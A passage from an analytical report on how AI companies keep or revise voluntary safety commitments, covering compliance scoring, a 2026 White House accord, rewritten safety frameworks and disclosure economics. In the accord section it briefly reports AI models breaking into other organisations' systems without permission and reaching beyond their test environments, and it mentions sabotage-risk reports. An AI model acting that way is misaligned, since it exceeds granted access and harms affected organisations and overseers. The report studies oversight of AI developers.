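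Palantir's marks also show how much a default can raise a company's score. Of its 14 points in the table, 7 were for promises that did not apply to it. Most of the 92% for marking sound and images came from the same default, since nine of the 16 companies made no models that produce either. Without all such points, the overall average falls only to 48 or 49%, so the defaults affect some companies' scores much more than the main result.

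Early signatories did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the cut-off, so the first group's two-month head start explains little of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Apple signed later and had only five months. The gap was wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other companies. The six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 39%. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, which is far too little to account for the gap.

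### One indicator in detail

An insider threat is an employee or contractor who might steal or leak what the company wants to protect. Signatories promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program" to match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Their criterion omitted the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because nobody outside the company could have judged either.

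Anthropic got the point because its published safety policy mentions an insider risk programme among its security standards. OpenAI got a zero because the search found no evidence of one. Amazon, which had published nothing specific to its Nova models, also got a zero. So did Salesforce, which sells insider-threat detection to its customers but had not made clear that it used such detection to guard its own AI systems. Palantir got the point by default, so two of the 16 companies passed.

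Anthropic received the point for writing that it had a programme. The point does not show that the programme catches anyone, or even that it was running. OpenAI's zero shows only that OpenAI had not written an equivalent sentence. OpenAI may have guarded its weights better than Anthropic did, but outsiders had no way to tell.

### What a zero means

A zero can mean that the company broke its promise, that it kept the promise but didn't report it, or that the promise hardly applied to it. The most likely explanation depends on the promise, which is why the last column of the table matters. A company can run an excellent insider-threat programme without disclosing it, and has some reason to keep it quiet. But a bounty scheme is of little use unless the people who might report flaws know that it exists. Eight companies scored zero on bounties, and most of them probably had not done what they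 promised.

The clearest failures are in public reporting, because a company breaks that commitment simply by not publishing the information. Companies missed about a third of the points in this area. Wang and colleagues judged that even OpenAI missed two of the seven, because it had not fully described its flagship model's limitations or stated which uses the model was suited to. These failures are less serious than leaving model weights unprotected, but the evidence for them is much stronger.

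High scores should be read with the same caution, because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for an action that furthered a commitment even if it was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because it had written a framework for managing risks. The method excluded press coverage, so OpenAI could not lose the point over Kahn's report that its safety team never came close to getting its promised share of computing power.

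The rule that silence counts against a company is the most disputable part of the method, since only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the companies had publicised their promises widely and had themselves spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that relying on companies' own publications is fair because it leaves each company in control of its score. On model weights, they add that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so disclosing that much is evidently possible, and other companies could probably do the same without helping anyone steal the weights.

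This defence is persuasive on whether companies accounted for their promises but weaker on what they did, and the 52% should not be read as the share of promises kept. The score also cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model will do that anyway. The study scored no companies outside the accord, so it has no comparison group like the non-member chemical plants that made Responsible Care look so much worse.

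Companies' accounts of their own compliance did not always help show whether they had kept their promises. Meta counted its public documents as "information sharing", a term Wang and colleagues took to mean sharing more than was already public. Salesforce cited a bounty programme without saying that it covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page is still the company's own account, but it lets critics see which action is supposed to satisfy which promise.

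### Elections and safety frameworks

At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight pledges, which included building watermarks, assessing models for election risks, labelling fakes, educating voters and being transparent with the public. Because they had pledged transparency, signatories that did not report had a weaker excuse than they would have had under most of the White House commitments.

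The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies reported on three occasions. In May 2024 Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to ask them what they had done, and 85% sent him some information. Fewer than half provided an update for the accord's own website that September. In December the Brennan Center, a policy institute, asked all 27 for more, and 12 replied. Fewer companies answered when the request came from people with no power over them. They may have answered the senator because of his office, or they may have lost interest once the US election was over.

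The Brennan Center graded companies generously in its review. It accepted their statements without checking them, excused companies from pledges that did not fit their products, and used the best grade a company had earned on any of the three occasions. It still rated many pledges as only partly met because the companies gave so little detail. Google cited €25 million for a fact-checking fund, but the social network X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without explaining what they did about it. The accord set no measures of progress and gave outside groups no chance to audit the companies' claims, so the Brennan Center often could not tell whether even the detailed reports were true.

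It also notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, just as falling emissions didn't show that Responsible Care worked. Deceptive content might have had little effect that year even if no one had signed.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had already made commitments at the White House. The others included Elon Musk's AI company xAI and developers from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Among other things, each of the sixteen promised to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

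This promise was better than most because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether the document had been published. By the deadline, xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models but not those the company already offered. Outsiders could see this without leaks or a scoring system, but they could not tell whether the companies that did publish were following their frameworks. Companies can also change their frameworks, since they write them themselves.

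### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, not only for systems more capable than people. Most of the companies sent their chief executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, while OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, attended but did not sign, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), which also cites reports that Zuckerberg drafted the agreement.

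The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
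2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets any faults fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the clause on hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

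The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, and the table below checks them against the four tests of a checkable promise.

| Item and deadline | Specific? | Observable from outside? | Checker named? | Consequence of breach? |
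|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls: a roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | In part: areas of risk but no required level | Yes for the roadmap, no for the controls | Yes, the internal team and the auditor | None stated |
| Internal safety team by 31 December | In part: no size or powers | Only if the company announces it | Yes, the board committee | None stated |
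| External auditor, hired by 31 December | In part: no scope, access or finishing date | The hiring, if announced, but not the findings | Yes, the board committee | None stated |
| Board committee, which should "aim" to meet by 31 January | In part: an aim | Only if the company reports it | No | None stated |

The accord's biggest improvement over its predecessors is on the third test. In 2023 nobody had the job of checking whether a company kept its word. Each company has now promised to appoint an auditor, though the accord specifies only what kind, and people disagree about who should qualify. The accord's dates also help, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that can't answer will have missed a deadline.

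Stan points out that the promise sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and satisfy that part of the promise before the auditor had examined anything. Under the terms that webindia123 reports, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, with no duty to publish them. The signatories declare that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but people who never see the findings have to trust the board's account of them, much as people outside the nuclear industry have to trust INPO's.

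A subtler weakness is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, and the company decides what it intends. If the company sets modest standards and meets them, an honest and competent auditor will have to report that its controls work. The chemical industry's audits after 2005 had the same weakness and made no measurable difference. The AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could solve the problem if the standards are demanding.

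For now, the accord is also weak evidence of which companies are careful. Hiring an auditor of its choice costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, and outside evaluators were already working at Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving the auditor full access and publishing its findings would harm a careless company far more than a careful one, so outsiders could learn a lot from which companies were willing to promise that.

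Companies face no penalty under the accord for breaking their promises. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The closest thing to a threat came in October, when the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It did not specify the consequences. Trump has also talked of a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but named no members.

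The administration argues that it gets more from AI companies by working with them than by regulating them. The vice president defended this preference on the day of the signing, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In their text, the signatories say that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law ever requires them.

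The companies went from signatures to deadlines in about nine weeks, while a federal bill on AI safety was stuck in Congress. The heads of the companies signed in person beside the president, so a breach would be more embarrassing than if a policy department had made the promise. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If companies believed that failure would bring regulation, the accord would have some of the backing that the nuclear regulator gave to INPO.

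That argument depends on companies believing that a missed deadline would lead to new AI rules. They have little reason to expect this, because Trump has resisted calls for such rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken beforehand, in mid-September, and cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Naming an auditor in January will not show them whether the companies have done more since, unless the auditor is free to publish its findings.

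## Safety policies that companies write and can rewrite

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are far more detailed than the accord that prompted them, but each company can change its own without anyone else's permission.

### How a framework works

A safety framework consists largely of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and a person or board decides whether the rule applies. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's history, and the entry for 10 February 2026 gives an example of all four parts:

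1. The capability threshold. One threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research.
2. The test. Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do this.
3. The required safeguard. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the most immediate risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and explained how the company had reduced them.
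4. The decision. Anthropic determined that the model was below the threshold, so the requirement did not apply.

Anthropic conceded that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that the model had reached the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised to when it launched an earlier model.

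A weak test can keep a safeguard from applying by placing a model below a threshold it has crossed. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Such tests may underestimate a model's abilities, though Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely.

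Vague wording can have the same effect. In early 2026 Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that would compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. A model would probably reach the productivity threshold sooner, because researchers also need chips for their experiments and may not make progress twice as fast when they are twice as productive. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress, and described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

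OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it is too vague about how much assurance the safeguards must give. The commentary also says that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical capability.

A company that controls the text of its promise can change it, however precise the wording is. The condition for keeping a promise, *p* × *L* > *S*, covers only the choice between keeping it and breaking it. Let *R* be the company's loss from changing the promise, mainly through criticism and lost trust. If the company thinks only about money, it will keep the promise as written only when *S* is smaller than both *p* × *L* and *R*. Suppose it would save $10 million by not complying and faces an expected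 loss of $15 million if it breaks the promise. It would keep a promise that it could not change. But if it would lose only $2 million from the bad publicity of a rewrite, it will rewrite the promise. Better detection of breaches won't prevent this, because the company won't be in breach of the new text.

### The 20% pledge after the team broke up

OpenAI never formally withdrew its 2023 pledge of computing power for research on controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders of the Superalignment team resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn's six sources said executives had routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. They also thought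 the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share.

That August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge. A U.S. Senate letter (2024) had asked whether OpenAI would honour it. In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last july". But in July 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment", and had described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, that existing work could count towards the 20%. OpenAI had said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gave Altman some basis for looking beyond one team, but not for including all safety work.

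The New Yorker published more figures in an April 2026 investigation of Altman. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest chips. Colleagues believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

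These figures are harder to compare with the pledge than they look. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but the sources gave a share of its total compute, which may have grown since then. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the 2023 amount, close to the 5% a year that one reading of the pledge implies. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of the compute at the end. But The New Yorker reports that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that OpenAI did not plan to catch up later.

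Breaking up the team made the pledge harder to enforce, because the team's leaders knew how much compute they were getting and had strong reason to complain if they got too little. OpenAI named no successor with the same claim to the 20%. By then the company had benefited from the promise, which Leike called "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Google's deleted pledge and late report

Google has entirely removed a pledge that limited how its AI could be used. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for anything else with the "principal purpose" of injuring people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products.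 In the same post, it promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, presents three new "core tenets" and says the company will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It gives several reasons for new principles: AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. These are serious reasons to reconsider a rule from 2018, but the announcement does not mention weapons or surveillance, so a reader would not learn from it which rule Google had dropped.

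About 14 months later, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that Google deleted the pledge to make way for the deal. The 2018 principles might even have permitted the deal, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people and the principles allowed other military work. But in 2018 staff could at least have cited a published promise. The contract describes Google's technology as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

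Keeping such a promise can be expensive. When Anthropic refused the same terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. In the notation above, the Pentagon, as the customer, had raised *S*. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a document that reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Google, which calls this document a model card, launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics considered this a breach of Google's White House and Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI calculates that the first safety report appeared almost a month after the public could use the model. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name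 them.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those who had tested the model.

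The delay was easy to verify, but the two sides disagreed about whether Google had broken a promise. Neither accord set a deadline for reports, and PauseAI claimed only that the delay broke the "spirit" of the commitment. It did accuse Google of an explicit violation for failing to state whether governments had taken part in the testing. The lawmakers asked Google for a timetable for future reports, which would leave much less room for dispute about any later delay.

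### An exception for rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced a revised Preparedness Framework with a clause about its competitors. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had actually changed,
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
3. judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
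4. keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

The clause drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported, and so did OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. The case for the clause is that a safeguard may achieve little once people who want to misuse AI can get the same help elsewhere. The company that keeps the safeguard still bears the full burden, while the public gets only part of the benefit. An openly stated exception is also better than a firm promise that the company would quietly abandon under pressure.

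The objection is that every developer can use another's carelessness to justify its own. OpenAI's fourth condition, if OpenAI honours it, limits this by keeping its safeguards above the rival's level, and two companies with the same clause could not undercut each other indefinitely. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Outsiders can check only one of the conditions, the public acknowledgement. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's system is high-risk, whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the adjustment would add to the danger.

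### Eight versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history, largely because the company publishes its old versions.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Anthropic's reason in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | To manage risk in proportion as AI advances |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Avoids rushed, lower-quality tests |
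| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Clarifies when models need stronger safeguards |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from a security standard | None; called "minor" |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; pause commitment gone; safety roadmaps and risk reports added | Explained in a separate post |
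| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Oversight trust gains a say in external reviews | None |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised | Tracks the threat of concern better |

Not every change weakened the policy. Version 2.1, for example, added a threshold. Version 2.2 did weaken the policy, regardless of how it was labeled. The security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

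Under Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause, and call version 3.0 the most significant update yet. Pausing became optional, and version 3.1 spelled out that Anthropic would "remain free" to do so whenever it thinks fit.

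Anthropic published the rewrite two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold. The timing shows that a company can change a rule just as the rule is becoming likely to apply, when outsiders have no way to tell whether the company is acting on what it has learned or avoiding the rule. The dates don't show Anthropic's motive, since it could have been preparing the rewrite for months.

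Anthropic (2026) wrote that after more than two years it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Competition was also part of the argument, which PC Gamer summarized in a headline by calling a pause "basically pointless when everybody else is blazing ahead". If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore opens with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the chapters on the company's own roadmap and reports, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

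*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider this a broken promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much. In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a company that wants its promise to depend on its rivals can put that condition in the promise itself. People who read that Anthropic was required to pause had reason to think the company could not drop that requirement simply by changing its mind.

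The old commitment was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and outsiders could hardly have verified that it was keeping its promise. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it dropped that commitment and added regular reports, which anyone can confirm exist. The reports increase disclosure, but they cannot stop a training run.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay suggests that a company may slow down without a binding rule. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has made enough progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our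 safety and security progress by January". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same month that set out principles for AI legislation, Amodei (2026) wrote that risk depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and his company's delay is evidence only of willingness.

### Why a policy needs to change

Anthropic's first policy shows why a fixed text would be a mistake. It called for a sixfold safety buffer in scaling, so that tests would give warning before a more powerful model became dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that nobody on its staff had a technique for predicting one with confidence. A company bound to the original wording would have had to stop work or produce a number it did not believe.

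Deadlines raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the extra time had made them better. It then extended the interval between tests to six months. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it could also let a dangerous ability go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking its own compliance. Outsiders might accept the flexibility more readily if someone other than Anthropic tracked its compliance.

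A good arrangement would therefore make *R* low when a company corrects a mistake and high when it exempts itself from an inconvenient rule. The two kinds of change can look identical on paper, and the company will describe both as improvements.

### Making a rewrite harder

A public change log is the easiest remedy. Anthropic's log links to every version and offers a "redline", a copy that marks each deletion and insertion, for four of the seven revisions. A redline lets readers judge whether a revision is minor. Version 3.0, the most important revision, has none, presumably because a full rewrite leaves little to compare line by line. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including the revised thresholds.

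Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or altered. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all its bounty programme's participants combined. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal. Readers can confirm that the company did not lower the target afterwards, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met it. Such a log is useful only if nobody can alter it unnoticed, which independent archives and the cryptographic timestamps described later can help ensure.

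The public can learn of a change from a log only after it has happened, so companies could also give notice, which would allow staff, customers and officials time to object. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect, and the press reported Google's deletion a day after Google had made it. A company could promise 60 days' notice before it loosens a rule and none before it tightens one, since a developer that discovers a new danger should act at once. It could also promise to judge each model under the version in force when its training began, so that it could not loosen a threshold for a model that was already close to it. Companies would object that 60 days is a long time in a fast-moving field to follow a rule they believe is wrong, and they would need an exception for emergencies. They should have to publish a reason each time they use the exception, or it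 will make the notice period meaningless.

Board approval gives the decision to people who have a duty to look beyond the next product. But a board is still part of the company, and it may lose its independence in a conflict. In November 2023 Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team and sat on OpenAI's board, voted with other directors to dismiss Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's problems in getting compute worsened after that, though another said they had existed from the start.

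A stronger check would be to let an outside body block any revision that weakens a safeguard, but no developer in these cases did so. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. These powers do not include a veto over changes to the policy, and Anthropic created the trust itself. An outside body with a veto would need enough technical knowledge to tell when a revision is a correction and enough access to check the company's reasons. An evaluator already working inside the company might have both.

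Some laws now require developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI addresses such duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It plans to "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework alongside that document, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. Promises that exceed the legal requirements will therefore stay in the document that OpenAI has more freedom to rewrite.

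## What outsiders learn from company reports and from insiders

A safety framework describes what a company intends to do. Outsiders learn what it has done mostly from the company's own reports, and occasionally from an employee who speaks out. Companies prefer to publish good news, but two economists argued in 1981 that voluntary reports can reveal almost everything, because outsiders can draw conclusions from what a company leaves out.

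### Why silence ought to give a company away

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this result separately. They assumed that a firm can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can check whatever it publishes.

Suppose four AI developers would score 80, 60, 40 and 20 points on a reliable safety test. Each knows its own score. Outsiders know the four scores but not which developer has which, and every developer wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible.

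1. If nobody publishes, outsiders credit each developer with the average, 50. The developer with 80 points gains by publishing.
2. The three silent developers now average 40, so the one with 60 points gains by publishing.
3. The last two average 30, so the one with 40 points publishes too.
4. Only one developer is still silent, and outsiders can work out that it has 20 points.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Once it is complete, outsiders correctly assume the worst of a silent firm. This reasoning partly supports Wang and colleagues' rule of scoring a company zero wherever it had published nothing.

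In real markets, voluntary disclosure is only partial. Until 1994, US food companies could mostly choose whether to list a product's fat content on the label. Alan Mathios found in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) that low-fat salad dressings listed it, while most of the fattier ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so some shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about dressings that didn't list their fat content.

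### What stops the unravelling

Outsiders may not know whether a silent firm has any evidence to publish, a problem Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose the example now has eight developers, two at each score of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and only one of each pair has run the test. If the tested developers with 80 and 60 points publish, six stay silent: the four untested developers, whose true scores average 50, and the tested developers with 40 and 20. Outsiders cannot tell these six apart, so they rate each at the group's average of about 43. The tested developer with 40 points would lower its standing by publishing, so it stays silent. The one with 20 points gains more from silence, because outsiders rate it at more than twice its true score.

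In this example, the developer with 40 points would publish if outsiders knew that more than two-thirds of developers had run the test, because a silent developer would then be more likely to be hiding something. Requiring companies to run tests and to say that they have done so could therefore lead them to publish more results, even if they remained free to withhold them.

Publishing can also harm a developer, for the legitimate reasons of security and trade secrecy described earlier. If publishing does each of the four developers as much harm as losing 15 points of reputation, the top two still publish. The third would get a benefit of 25 points if it published and 30 if it didn't, so it stays silent, as does the worst.

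If outsiders cannot check what firms publish, the argument fails, because any developer can announce a score of 80 and outsiders are back to assuming 50 for everyone. Selective publication is a subtler problem, because every published statement can be true. For example, a developer might run 20 tests and publish only the 12 it passed. Readers who know that it ran 20 will suspect that it failed the other eight, but readers who see only the 12 have no particular reason for suspicion.

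People may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports an experiment in which one player knew a secret number and could either reveal it to a second player or say nothing. The second player then had to guess the number. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, and the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers on average.

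### System cards and risk reports

A system card contains some claims that outsiders can check and some that they can't. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions, so researchers would probably catch a developer that exaggerated its score. Unravelling, in which companies disclose even mediocre results because outsiders would take silence as a bad sign, should therefore work fairly well for benchmark scores.

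The tests that matter most for safety are harder for outsiders to repeat. Developers keep their test questions about biological weapons secret for good reason, and they may test a version of the model that lacks the safeguards in the version customers use. When a developer reports that such a version gave no dangerous help, readers cannot tell how hard the testers tried to get it. Anthropic once left basic techniques out of its tests, and readers learned this only because Anthropic told them.

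Risk reports, in which a developer periodically assesses the overall danger from its models and safeguards, depend even more on internal records and judgement. Anthropic's August 2026 report also has a private version. Outsiders can check the public version for contradictions or omitted risks, but they cannot compare its conclusions with the logs behind them.

Bad news from a company about itself is easier to believe than good news. In the week of David Robinson's resignation, discussed below, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A careless developer would have been less likely to run such a test, act on the failure and disclose it. By the Bayesian reasoning used earlier, the announcement is therefore better evidence of care than an announcement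 that the model had passed, though it does not show how many other failures OpenAI judged acceptable.

### Two indexes

Two groups score developers on what they disclose. One produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures openness. For the 2025 edition, a team of academic researchers drew up 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a developer could disclose, such as how much compute it used to train its main model. The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the team wrote reports on six others from the information it could find. It scored these 13 companies and sent them their scores. Nearly all the changes it then made were in response to what the companies told it.

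*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Part of the apparent fall in 2025 may come from the method, since the new edition rewrote the indicators and scored several developers for the first time. Even so, a fall is hard to reconcile with unravelling, in which competition should push companies to publish more. The large frontier developers mostly scored in the middle. The index suggests that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

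The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades safety practices more broadly in its AI Safety Index. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) lists the six areas the index covers: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of academics and governance experts gives the grades. For the December 2025 edition, the panel used public material and a survey that five of the eight companies answered, Fortune (2025) reported.

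In the Summer 2026 edition, none of nine companies did better than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three on the scale that American universities use, where an A is worth 4:

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |

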